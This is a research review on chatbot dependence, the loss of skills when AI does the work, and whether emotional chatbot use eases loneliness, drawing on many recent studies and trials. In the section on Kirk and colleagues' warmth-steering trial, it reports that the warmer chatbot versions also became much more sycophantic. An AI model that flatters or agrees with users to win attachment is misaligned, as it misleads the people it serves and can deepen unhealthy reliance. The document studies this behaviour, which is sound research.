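Severe cases are rare in a sample of 114, so Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, went looking for them on Reddit. This is the research behind the University of British Columbia's accounts of failed attempts to quit. Three coders worked through posts and comments from 14 forums and kept 334 in which people reported their own addictive use. They identified three types:

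- Escapist roleplay (125 entries). The writer is immersed in stories with invented characters, often at the expense of life outside them.
- Pseudosocial companion (86 entries). The writer is emotionally attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend, relative or partner.
- Epistemic rabbit hole (13 entries). The writer can't stop asking questions, and may insist that it is productive.

In all the types, people can get exactly what they want with very little effort, which the researchers call the "AI genie" in their title. But the types seem to need different remedies. Among roleplayers, substitutes such as writing, drawing or a new hobby helped in 18 of 19 reports. Spending more time with real people helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three roleplayers. These numbers are too small to guide treatment, but the difference makes sense, since roleplayers who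 miss a story may not be looking for a friend.

Symptoms appeared in 197 of the entries. Of those, 55% described preoccupation, 32% a conflict with other parts of life, 23% failed attempts to cut down and 19% withdrawal. So even among people who called their use addictive, the most common symptom was preoccupation, which fits an enthusiast equally well. These percentages somewhat understate the other symptoms, because someone who posts about missing a character may not think to mention a failed exam.

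Shen and colleagues present their findings as evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct behavioral addiction. But some of the writers may have had an underlying problem. In 22 entries, the writers linked their roleplay to maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life. One had struggled with it long before downloading Character.AI, which then made it much worse. A clinician might reasonably treat the daydreaming as the main problem.

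### Looking for dependence in the conversations themselves

Saved conversations don't depend on anyone's memory or the wording of a survey. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Three to five annotators read each transcript and checked it for 14 behaviors that might indicate emotional overreliance, defined as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They separately checked for 35 kinds of harm, counting a harm only if it was connected to the chatbot. At least one of the behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and harm appeared in 10.5%.

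The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds. Two behaviors, sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a real companion, made up 62% of what the annotators marked as possible overreliance. Sharma and colleagues' grading scheme doesn't count such disclosure as dependency, and Nguyen and colleagues say that disclosure and attachment aren't harmful in themselves. Behaviors closer to dependence were much rarer. In sixteen transcripts someone relied on the chatbot for comfort or emotional support, in five someone had less need for other people, and in one someone kept returning despite trying to stop.

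The harms are also hard to interpret. "Dependency" was one of the 35 harms, so overreliance and harm overlap partly by definition. Other harms had little to do with dependence. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name. He was furious and heartbroken, but such a reply would upset plenty of people who could easily do without the software.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviors automatically. Three openly available models, given various instructions and examples, reached the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14. All of them failed to detect compulsive return and a reduced need for other people, the two behaviors with the fewest examples. Half of the chat histories with usable dates also covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show somebody compulsively coming back night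 after night.

The successful detectors would be less precise outside the test, where the behavior they look for can be much rarer. In the test, one message in five showed the behavior. In the full set of transcripts, users claimed that the chatbot was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable in only 16 of 12,726 messages. Suppose a detector catches 95% of such claims and wrongly flags 1% of other messages, roughly matching the best detector's test score for this behavior. It would find 15 of the real claims and raise 127 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms would be wrong. Half of the test's negative examples were deliberately difficult, so the real rate of false alarms might be lower. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that precision at realistic rates still needs testing, and they recommend looking for recurring patterns instead of reacting to single messages.

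They had also removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of roleplay, since a character's despair isn't necessarily the user's. That was sensible, but roleplayers were the largest group in the Reddit study. A monitoring system that excluded fiction would miss many of the people who say they can't stop, but including it would flag users who are only writing about distressed characters.

### Which signals are worth attention?

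Time spent is easy to record but also easy to misread. Session length did not separate Milton's two groups, and frequency of use can't distinguish the salesman from an editor who checks forty sentences a day with a chatbot but could do it all by hand. A change in use is somewhat more informative. Milton's self-described dependent group said their use had increased a lot, while the others said theirs had increased a little. Shen and colleagues found use spreading to more conversations, tasks and kinds of support, which a daily timer could miss. They did not find people needing ever longer sessions for the same effect.

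A timer can't record why people use a chatbot, and the one-year follow-up suggests that purpose matters more than frequency. Emotional use is a reason to ask further questions, but it isn't by itself a sign of dependence. Many people take their feelings to a chatbot without having any of the problems on Yu's list, and the people in the rabbit-hole group couldn't stop even though they were looking for information.

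Distress helps identify dependence when it comes from losing access to the chatbot. General unhappiness may be why someone opened the app, and anger at a bad reply shows only that the reply mattered to them. Conversation records mix all three kinds of distress, because people write about it whatever the cause.

Failed attempts to cut down and damage to sleep, work or relationships remain the strongest signs of dependence, but they are the hardest to measure. They are rare among ordinary users and mostly happen away from the screen. Questionnaires detect them only if people answer honestly, and people who hide their chatbot use from their family may well hide it from researchers too.

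Even these signs would miss the salesman, whose work goes well as long as the chatbot is running. In the scales Milton and Suh used, people rate how upset they feel without access, but not what they get done without it. Asking whether his e-mails went out on the day of the last outage would be more likely to identify him.

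## What happens to people's own skills when a chatbot does the work?

Several of the young adults who felt dependent on chatbots doubted they could still manage without them. Researchers can test such worries directly by letting people work with a chatbot and then taking it away.

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to an external aid. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of writing notes, using a calculator and searching the web. People usually do better with such an aid and sometimes do worse when it is missing.

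Offloading to a chatbot can have three effects. A person may get better results while using it, may learn less from the work than they would have alone, and may do worse once it is gone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do unaided at the start and K₁ for what they can do unaided later, so that the change is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Suppose two trainees each score 20 out of 100 on a test. A month later, the one who worked alone scores 60 and the one who used a chatbot scores 45. The chatbot may have reduced the second trainee's learning by 15 points, but she still gained 25. She would have lost skill only if her score had fallen below 20. Most chatbot experiments compare two groups in this way, so they mainly measure missed learning. The closest evidence on losing an established skill comes from hospitals.

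### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and were told to finish as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

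The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer who had it. Shen and Tamkin think working through those errors taught people how Trio behaves. Several people in the AI group said afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

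The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what anyone remembered a month later. The programmers also received a flat $150, which gave them little reason to slow down to learn.

### Taking the assistant away

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. People solved fraction problems in the first two and answered reading-comprehension questions in the third. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

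| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the assistant could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. In the repeat, they screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

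Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in all three experiments, and wrong answers account for the rest. In the repeat experiment, the difference in skipping could, on its own, have been due to chance. People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, but those with the assistant had missed some practice, and some of them also seem to have stopped trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a few instant answers, ordinary effort feels slower than it used to. But people could skip without penalty and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they might have tried harder at something they cared about. They were also tested immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

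*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. It gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored about 7 points higher on a closed-book test than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, which might explain about a fifth of the early gain, but nobody did on the second.

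Different incentives may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct test answer. All the students had the same amount of time, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, by contrast, were trying to finish quickly. No experiment has yet varied only the incentive, but it probably makes a difference.

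Outside a laboratory, students can use the time they save for something else. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Ten-year-olds showed no detectable change.

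On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student with a 60% chance of being right would drop to about 53%, though the margin of error is wide. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues could not tell which students had used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another change that would improve students' answers to word problems only on unsupervised tests.

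Classroom trials also give mixed results. Fan describes one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), with about a thousand high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% and lowered their later exam scores by 17%. In another trial, by Barcaui (2025), students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that students with early access to AI in a university course on mathematical proof got slightly better homework marks, but did about as well as the others on an exam without AI.

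People may not notice when a chatbot's help hasn't taught them anything. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a board game did better while an AI advised them. When they later played alone, they had no reliable advantage over people who had never received advice, but they rated their own success higher.

### Losing a skill one already had

The trials using fractions and Trio can't show whether an expert gets worse. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the programming and classroom trials do not by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. To establish one, researchers need to follow experienced people over months.

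*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff in radiation oncology, where specialists called dosimetrists plan radiation doses that kill a tumor and spare the organs around it. The hospital had introduced software that proposes a dose plan for staff to review and adjust. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting", meaning that he less often sensed when something was wrong with a plan.

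By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of them to make a plan without the software, and they managed but took longer than they used to. This is a believable account of experts getting out of practice, but it relies mostly on self-reports. The exercise was informal, and the study had no comparison group at a hospital without the software.

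Skill is easier to measure in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without the software, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the software caused that fall, it made experienced doctors worse at a task that affects whether patients get cancer. But the study covered only three months on either side of the change, and the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods.

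A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of the software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The inexperienced doctors improved while using it, from 31.9% to 39.5%, but showed no clear lasting change.

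The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a small loss, but it makes a loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely for doctors like these. However, the two studies counted different growths and tested doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors were working without the software while their clinics routinely used it, and may have come to expect its help. The Norwegian doctors had gone back to working without it.

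These findings make it plausible that even experts can get out of practice, but they don't show how quickly that would happen to someone who writes e-mails with ChatGPT. The colonoscopy software marks spots while the doctor still steers the instrument and examines the bowel. A chatbot can write the whole e-mail, which leaves the user less to practice. Unlike the colonoscopy software, though, it can also explain why one draft is better than another.

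There is less evidence about chatbots and experienced workers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a 2026 workplace experiment, asked people to complete a work task, some with AI, and then explain the cause of the problem without it, as if their boss had asked. Contractor and Reyes report that adults with less education kept some of the benefit without AI. They also cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not.

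Surveys are weaker evidence than any of these studies. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, office workers said they put less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. But *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes that Gerlich's participants rated their own critical thinking, that the study measured them at only one point in time, and that the article has since needed a correction. The link may also arise because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. People use tools largely to save effort, so putting less effort into a task doesn't show that they have lost the ability to do it. As the board-game players showed, people can also misjudge how well they do alone.

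### Ways of using a chatbot that preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had access to AI and sorted most of them by how they used it. The groups are very small, but the differences between them are large.

| What the programmers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
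| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least, so time spent with it wasn't what helped. People who typed out its code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it. Asking for explanations was associated with higher scores, but those programmers did only about as well as the group without AI, except for the two listed at the bottom of the table.

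Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in their second fractions experiment. People who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the handful of students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted much better essays than the control group, but they had no advantage when writing alone a week later.

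All these people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more careful. This is less of a worry in the fractions experiment, because the people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints had done about equally well on a pretest. But the pretest had only three easy fraction problems, so it was a poor measure of curiosity.

Randomized trials can deal with that problem by steering people toward one kind of use. In the school trial that Fan describes, some students got a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose even more than those of students with the ordinary version, and they showed no detectable loss on the exam. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments of this general kind, including that one. Steering improved later test scores in four, for example by requiring people to take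 notes. In one of the other two, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

There is less evidence on trying a task before asking a chatbot for help. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practiced responding with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved a great deal. But leaving learners to work everything out themselves can hold them back. In another trial, students who got only questions to reflect on revised their work less often than students who also got specific suggestions. Trying first therefore seems useful when people then ask what is wrong with their attempt.

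Some of the cancer specialists had invented their own ways to practice. One made a plan every week without the software. Another ran a contest in which the team guessed the software's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Ehsan and colleagues didn't test whether these habits preserved anyone's skill.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Many skills are not worth the time it takes to keep them. Hardly anyone misses being able to use a table of logarithms. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when an AI can supply it. They argue that people need debugging skills to supervise AI-written code, but that argument gets weaker as AI gets better at finding its own mistakes. A lower score on an unaided test is therefore not necessarily a harm, and a programmer who needs Trio for one afternoon may be right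 to learn nothing about it.

Lacking a skill matters more when other skills depend on it. Liu and colleagues use fractions as an example. A calculator can do them, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. An adult who has finished with algebra has much less at stake.

People's own skills also matter when they have to notice a tool's mistakes, as on the ship with the faulty GPS display. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a trial in India, Singapore and the United States in which chatbots helped people judge whether claims were true. A week later, those people showed no lasting improvement over a control group, and some analyses for India and Singapore showed a decline. If that holds up, people can't rely on practice with a chatbot's fact-checks to get better at checking facts themselves.

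Finally, a person may need the skill when the tool isn't available, or may want to keep it for its own sake. The dosimetrists worried about a week without their software, and some of the doctors were afraid of becoming button-pushers in a job they were proud of. For the salesman, an hour's outage is only a nuisance. Losing the ability to write to a customer would matter more if his next employer banned chatbots, or if he could no longer tell that a polite, fluent draft would make an angry customer angrier.

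## How does emotional dependence form, and does emotional use help people?

The salesman needs a chatbot for something he can no longer do well himself, while the widower who can't sleep without his nightly talk needs it for company. The widower may have lost no skill, so testing how well he does things without the chatbot wouldn't detect his need.

Psychologists explain needs like his by separating liking from wanting. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from an experience, while wanting is the drive to seek it out or keep it going. People mostly want what they enjoy, but they can also want something they don't enjoy, as when someone keeps scrolling on a phone at midnight long after it has stopped being fun. In a severe addiction, people keep pursuing a drug or a bet despite the harm it does them.

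Emotional dependence on a chatbot might form in stages. At first, the chatbot's warmth makes conversations feel good, so the person comes back. After a few weeks the pleasure fades, but by then stopping hurts. Kirk and colleagues ran two trials in 2025 to look for this pattern. They also measured the rise in relationship-seeking behavior among leading models.

### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues needed several versions of one chatbot that differed in warmth and as little else as possible. They used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations, because participants can undo written instructions such as "act like a close friend" by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

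As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that shape the reply. Kirk and colleagues had AI models write thousands of test cases, each with a warm, personal reply and a cold, formal one. From these they trained another list of numbers, the steering vector v. Adding v to the activations makes the warm reply more likely and the cold one less likely, and subtracting it does the opposite. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, they replaced the activations a with

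a + λv

where λ sets the dose. Each participant talked to one of five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The middle version was ordinary Llama. The warmer versions joked, described feelings and experiences of their own, and took a personal interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and impersonal.

In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily warmer as the steering strength, λ, rose, with little loss of coherence. The steering was also hard to undo. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its manner, its score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models given only written instructions.

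The model also became more sycophantic as it became warmer. On a standard test of sycophancy that Kirk and colleagues gave it, its score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. People with the warmer versions therefore probably got more agreement too, and the trials can't show whether they became attached to the warmth or the agreement.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They each talked to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The version, the topic (their personal lives or UK government policy), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations were all assigned at random. If people had picked their own version, lonely people might have chosen the warmest one, and their loneliness would have looked like its effect.

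In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. People were randomly assigned to versions within each trial but not to the trials themselves, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of them are less reliable than comparisons between warm and cold versions.

### What a month of conversations did

After the first conversation, people rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they got used to the cold ones. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more.

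The table shows how far the warm versions were ahead of the cold ones on other questions.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Lead of the warm versions |
| --- | --- |
| How likeable the chatbot was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling connected to it and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Wanting to discuss problems with it, or using its advice | 2.7 |
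| Seeing it as more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |

Warmth made the chatbot more attractive, but participants did not judge it more useful. Engagement, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical leading model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28. The closest of the five versions is the one at λ = 0.5, which produced the most attachment.

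The main measure of wanting was sadness at parting, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It is an imperfect measure, since people are sad at the end of a good holiday without depending on holidays. The question about future companionship is a closer measure. On that question, the warm versions had an effect after a month of conversations but no detectable effect after a single conversation.

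Sadness also grew by about 2 points a week across all the versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about to lose a small paid job, which may have contributed. But pay can't explain the gap between the warm and cold versions, because everyone earned the same. People's feeling of being understood fell by nearly 2 points a week, whereas friends usually come to understand each other better, even as the early excitement wears off.

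Because people don't always report their feelings accurately, Kirk and colleagues also tested their behavior. At the end, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. Some of this may be politeness. People with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and nearly 16% of them felt worse afterwards.

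For each participant, Kirk and colleagues then checked whether liking and sadness had risen or fallen over the month. In 23% of cases, sadness rose while liking fell, which they describe as a signal of dependency forming. Even tiny changes could count towards that figure. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would have shown both, which is more than the 23% observed. For most people, liking and sadness still moved in the same direction.

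The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed both rising sadness and falling liking. When people who discussed personal matters with a warm version were compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, the difference was one more in every 11. Warmth and personal conversation seem to make some people want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. But the trial measured only an early sign of dependence. Nobody checked whether these people slept badly, neglected friends or struggled to cope after the month ended.

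### Relief for an evening

Whether this attachment is a problem depends partly on what people get in return, and some experiments found a benefit. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested whether talking to a chatbot makes people feel less lonely. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, they varied the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot told to be useless had no effect, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness slightly. Fifteen minutes with one that was helpful, friendly and empathetic reduced loneliness significantly, about as much as talking to another person did. In another experiment, people who talked to the chatbot every day for a week also felt less lonely.

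The researchers chose what each person talked to, so self-selection can't explain the difference between the chatbots. They think the warm chatbot worked because it made people feel heard. Their results agree with those of Kirk and colleagues, who asked about mood just before and after each conversation. In that study, the warm versions improved mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, although this advantage shrank over the month.

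Feeling better for an hour is valuable to someone who is miserable at two in the morning. But a person can feel less lonely right after a conversation and be just as lonely two weeks later, so studies need to test the long-term effect separately.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues ran a study with 296 students in their first semester at university. Every day for two weeks, one group texted with a supportive chatbot, another texted with a fellow first-year student they didn't know, and the third wrote one sentence in a journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end, by around 9% according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

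The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain why it did worse. Another first-year student can become someone to sit with at lunch, which may matter more than how well they word a text. After the trial, the chatbot users were also less likely to continue than the students who had texted a person, and for most of them two weeks of empathy had not created a strong need for more.

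### A month of emotional use

Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being before and after the four weeks. They found no difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions, and the margin of error rules out a difference much bigger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. They also detected no difference in loneliness and social connection.

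That result compares warm chatbots with cold ones, not with having no chatbot. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their personal lives ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Those who discussed their personal lives were no worse off than people who had only one session, while those who debated policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations replaced something more useful rather than doing direct harm. But people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, so that explanation is tentative.

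Two other trials compared chatbot users with people who carried on with ordinary life or did something unrelated. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

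A trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect. If two equal groups contain N people in total, the smallest difference that researchers can expect to detect four times out of five is about

5.6 / √N standard deviations

before they adjust for how people scored at the start. For 183 people this is 0.41, which is far larger than any effect on emotional health that Kirk and colleagues found. The Replika trial makes a dramatic effect on the average user unlikely, but it doesn't show that there was none.

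Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike. The more humanlike they found it, the more they said it affected their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting connection leads people to humanize the chatbot, and that humanizing it increases its effect on their other relationships. But they randomly assigned only the activity, so the link could have another explanation. For example, someone who takes chatbots seriously might both describe Replika as humanlike and credit it with a large influence. The measure of influence also combined good and bad effects, so a high score did not necessarily mean harm.

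The largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. It asked half of its 12,365 participants, all French adults, to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while the others carried on as usual. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. After 28 days, the people in the conversation group were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the others, and they ate more dinners alone. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026) registered the main outcomes beforehand, so the researchers could not pick only the measures that showed harm.

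Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that participants rated the conversations as more pleasant than the control group did, but spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget suggested to her that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, making people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. Participants also ate more dinners alone, which fits that explanation and is harder to dismiss as a change in how people answer questions about feelings.

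Self-selection can't easily explain the French result, but the instruction to discuss something personal every day might. People who have to do this for a month may dwell on their troubles, whether they talk to a chatbot or write in a diary. The control group had no such task, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of daily attention to problems. Also, most people who use chatbots for comfort do so when they feel like it, not because a researcher asked them to. A trial this large can detect small changes, so the result doesn't mean the typical participant became much lonelier.

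The effect may also depend on what the chatbot replaces. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. If someone uses a chatbot during evenings they would have spent alone, it can't take much time away from friends. The pilot is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it is a reason not to assume the French average applies to everyone.

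### Are heavy users lonely because of the chatbot?

Outside trials, people choose how much they use a chatbot and what they use it for. If heavy users are lonelier than other people, the loneliness may have come before the heavy use, or a loss like the widower's may have caused both.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial of 981 people, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or open-ended). People who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so the trial can't show that longer use caused the loneliness or dependence.

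The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT researchers, reports that the more engaging voice did not leave people worse off than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but with less emotional dependence and problematic use when people used the chatbot moderately. Impersonal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users.

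This seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues, whose participants became more reliant when they discussed personal matters. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement. One of Kirk's questions about reliance was whether people had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice, and participants who had spent the week debating government policy had little advice to act on. Neither trial supports the rule that practical conversations are safe and emotional ones are dangerous. Both trials also lacked a group without a chatbot, so they can compare kinds of use but can't easily show whether people would have been better off with none.

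OpenAI also used software to analyze nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users. Most conversations contained no emotional cues. Even among heavy users of the voice mode, only a small group had emotional conversations much of the time, and they were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Average results can hide what happens to such a small group. If one user in a hundred got worse by one standard deviation while everyone else stayed the same, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations. Kirk's trial couldn't have detected such a small change, though 1% of a chatbot's users can be many people.

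In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where emotional use is easier to find. Of these, 237 donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. Only 12% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with one. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated sessions. Asking people for their main reason therefore misses much of the emotional use.

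Users who came mainly for companionship scored roughly half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so heavy use alone did not indicate a problem. This agrees with the one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues, in which emotional use accounted for more of the later problems than frequency of use did.

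The half-point gap doesn't show that companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, and their measure of well-being included loneliness, social support and belonging. People who seek company because they lack it will score low on those before they start using a chatbot. Users with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to use a chatbot for companionship, but the link was weak. Social networks, age, gender and the other background factors together explained only about 3% of the differences in who did so.

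Following people over time helps to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the surveys came four months apart and asked how often people had used chatbots for conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

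People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots socially more often by the next. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. If both links are causal, loneliness leads to chatbot use, which then makes the loneliness worse. That would be another way for dependence to form, even without a gap between liking and wanting, because the person would have fewer and fewer alternatives to the chatbot.

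However, only half of the loop appeared when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection instead of a single question about emotional isolation. People with less connection still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. The four-month gap also doesn't rule out a third cause. A woman whose marriage is slowly failing might start confiding in a chatbot in spring and feel more alone by summer, whatever the chatbot tells her. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as breakups and moves, but a gradual decline is harder to record. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory.

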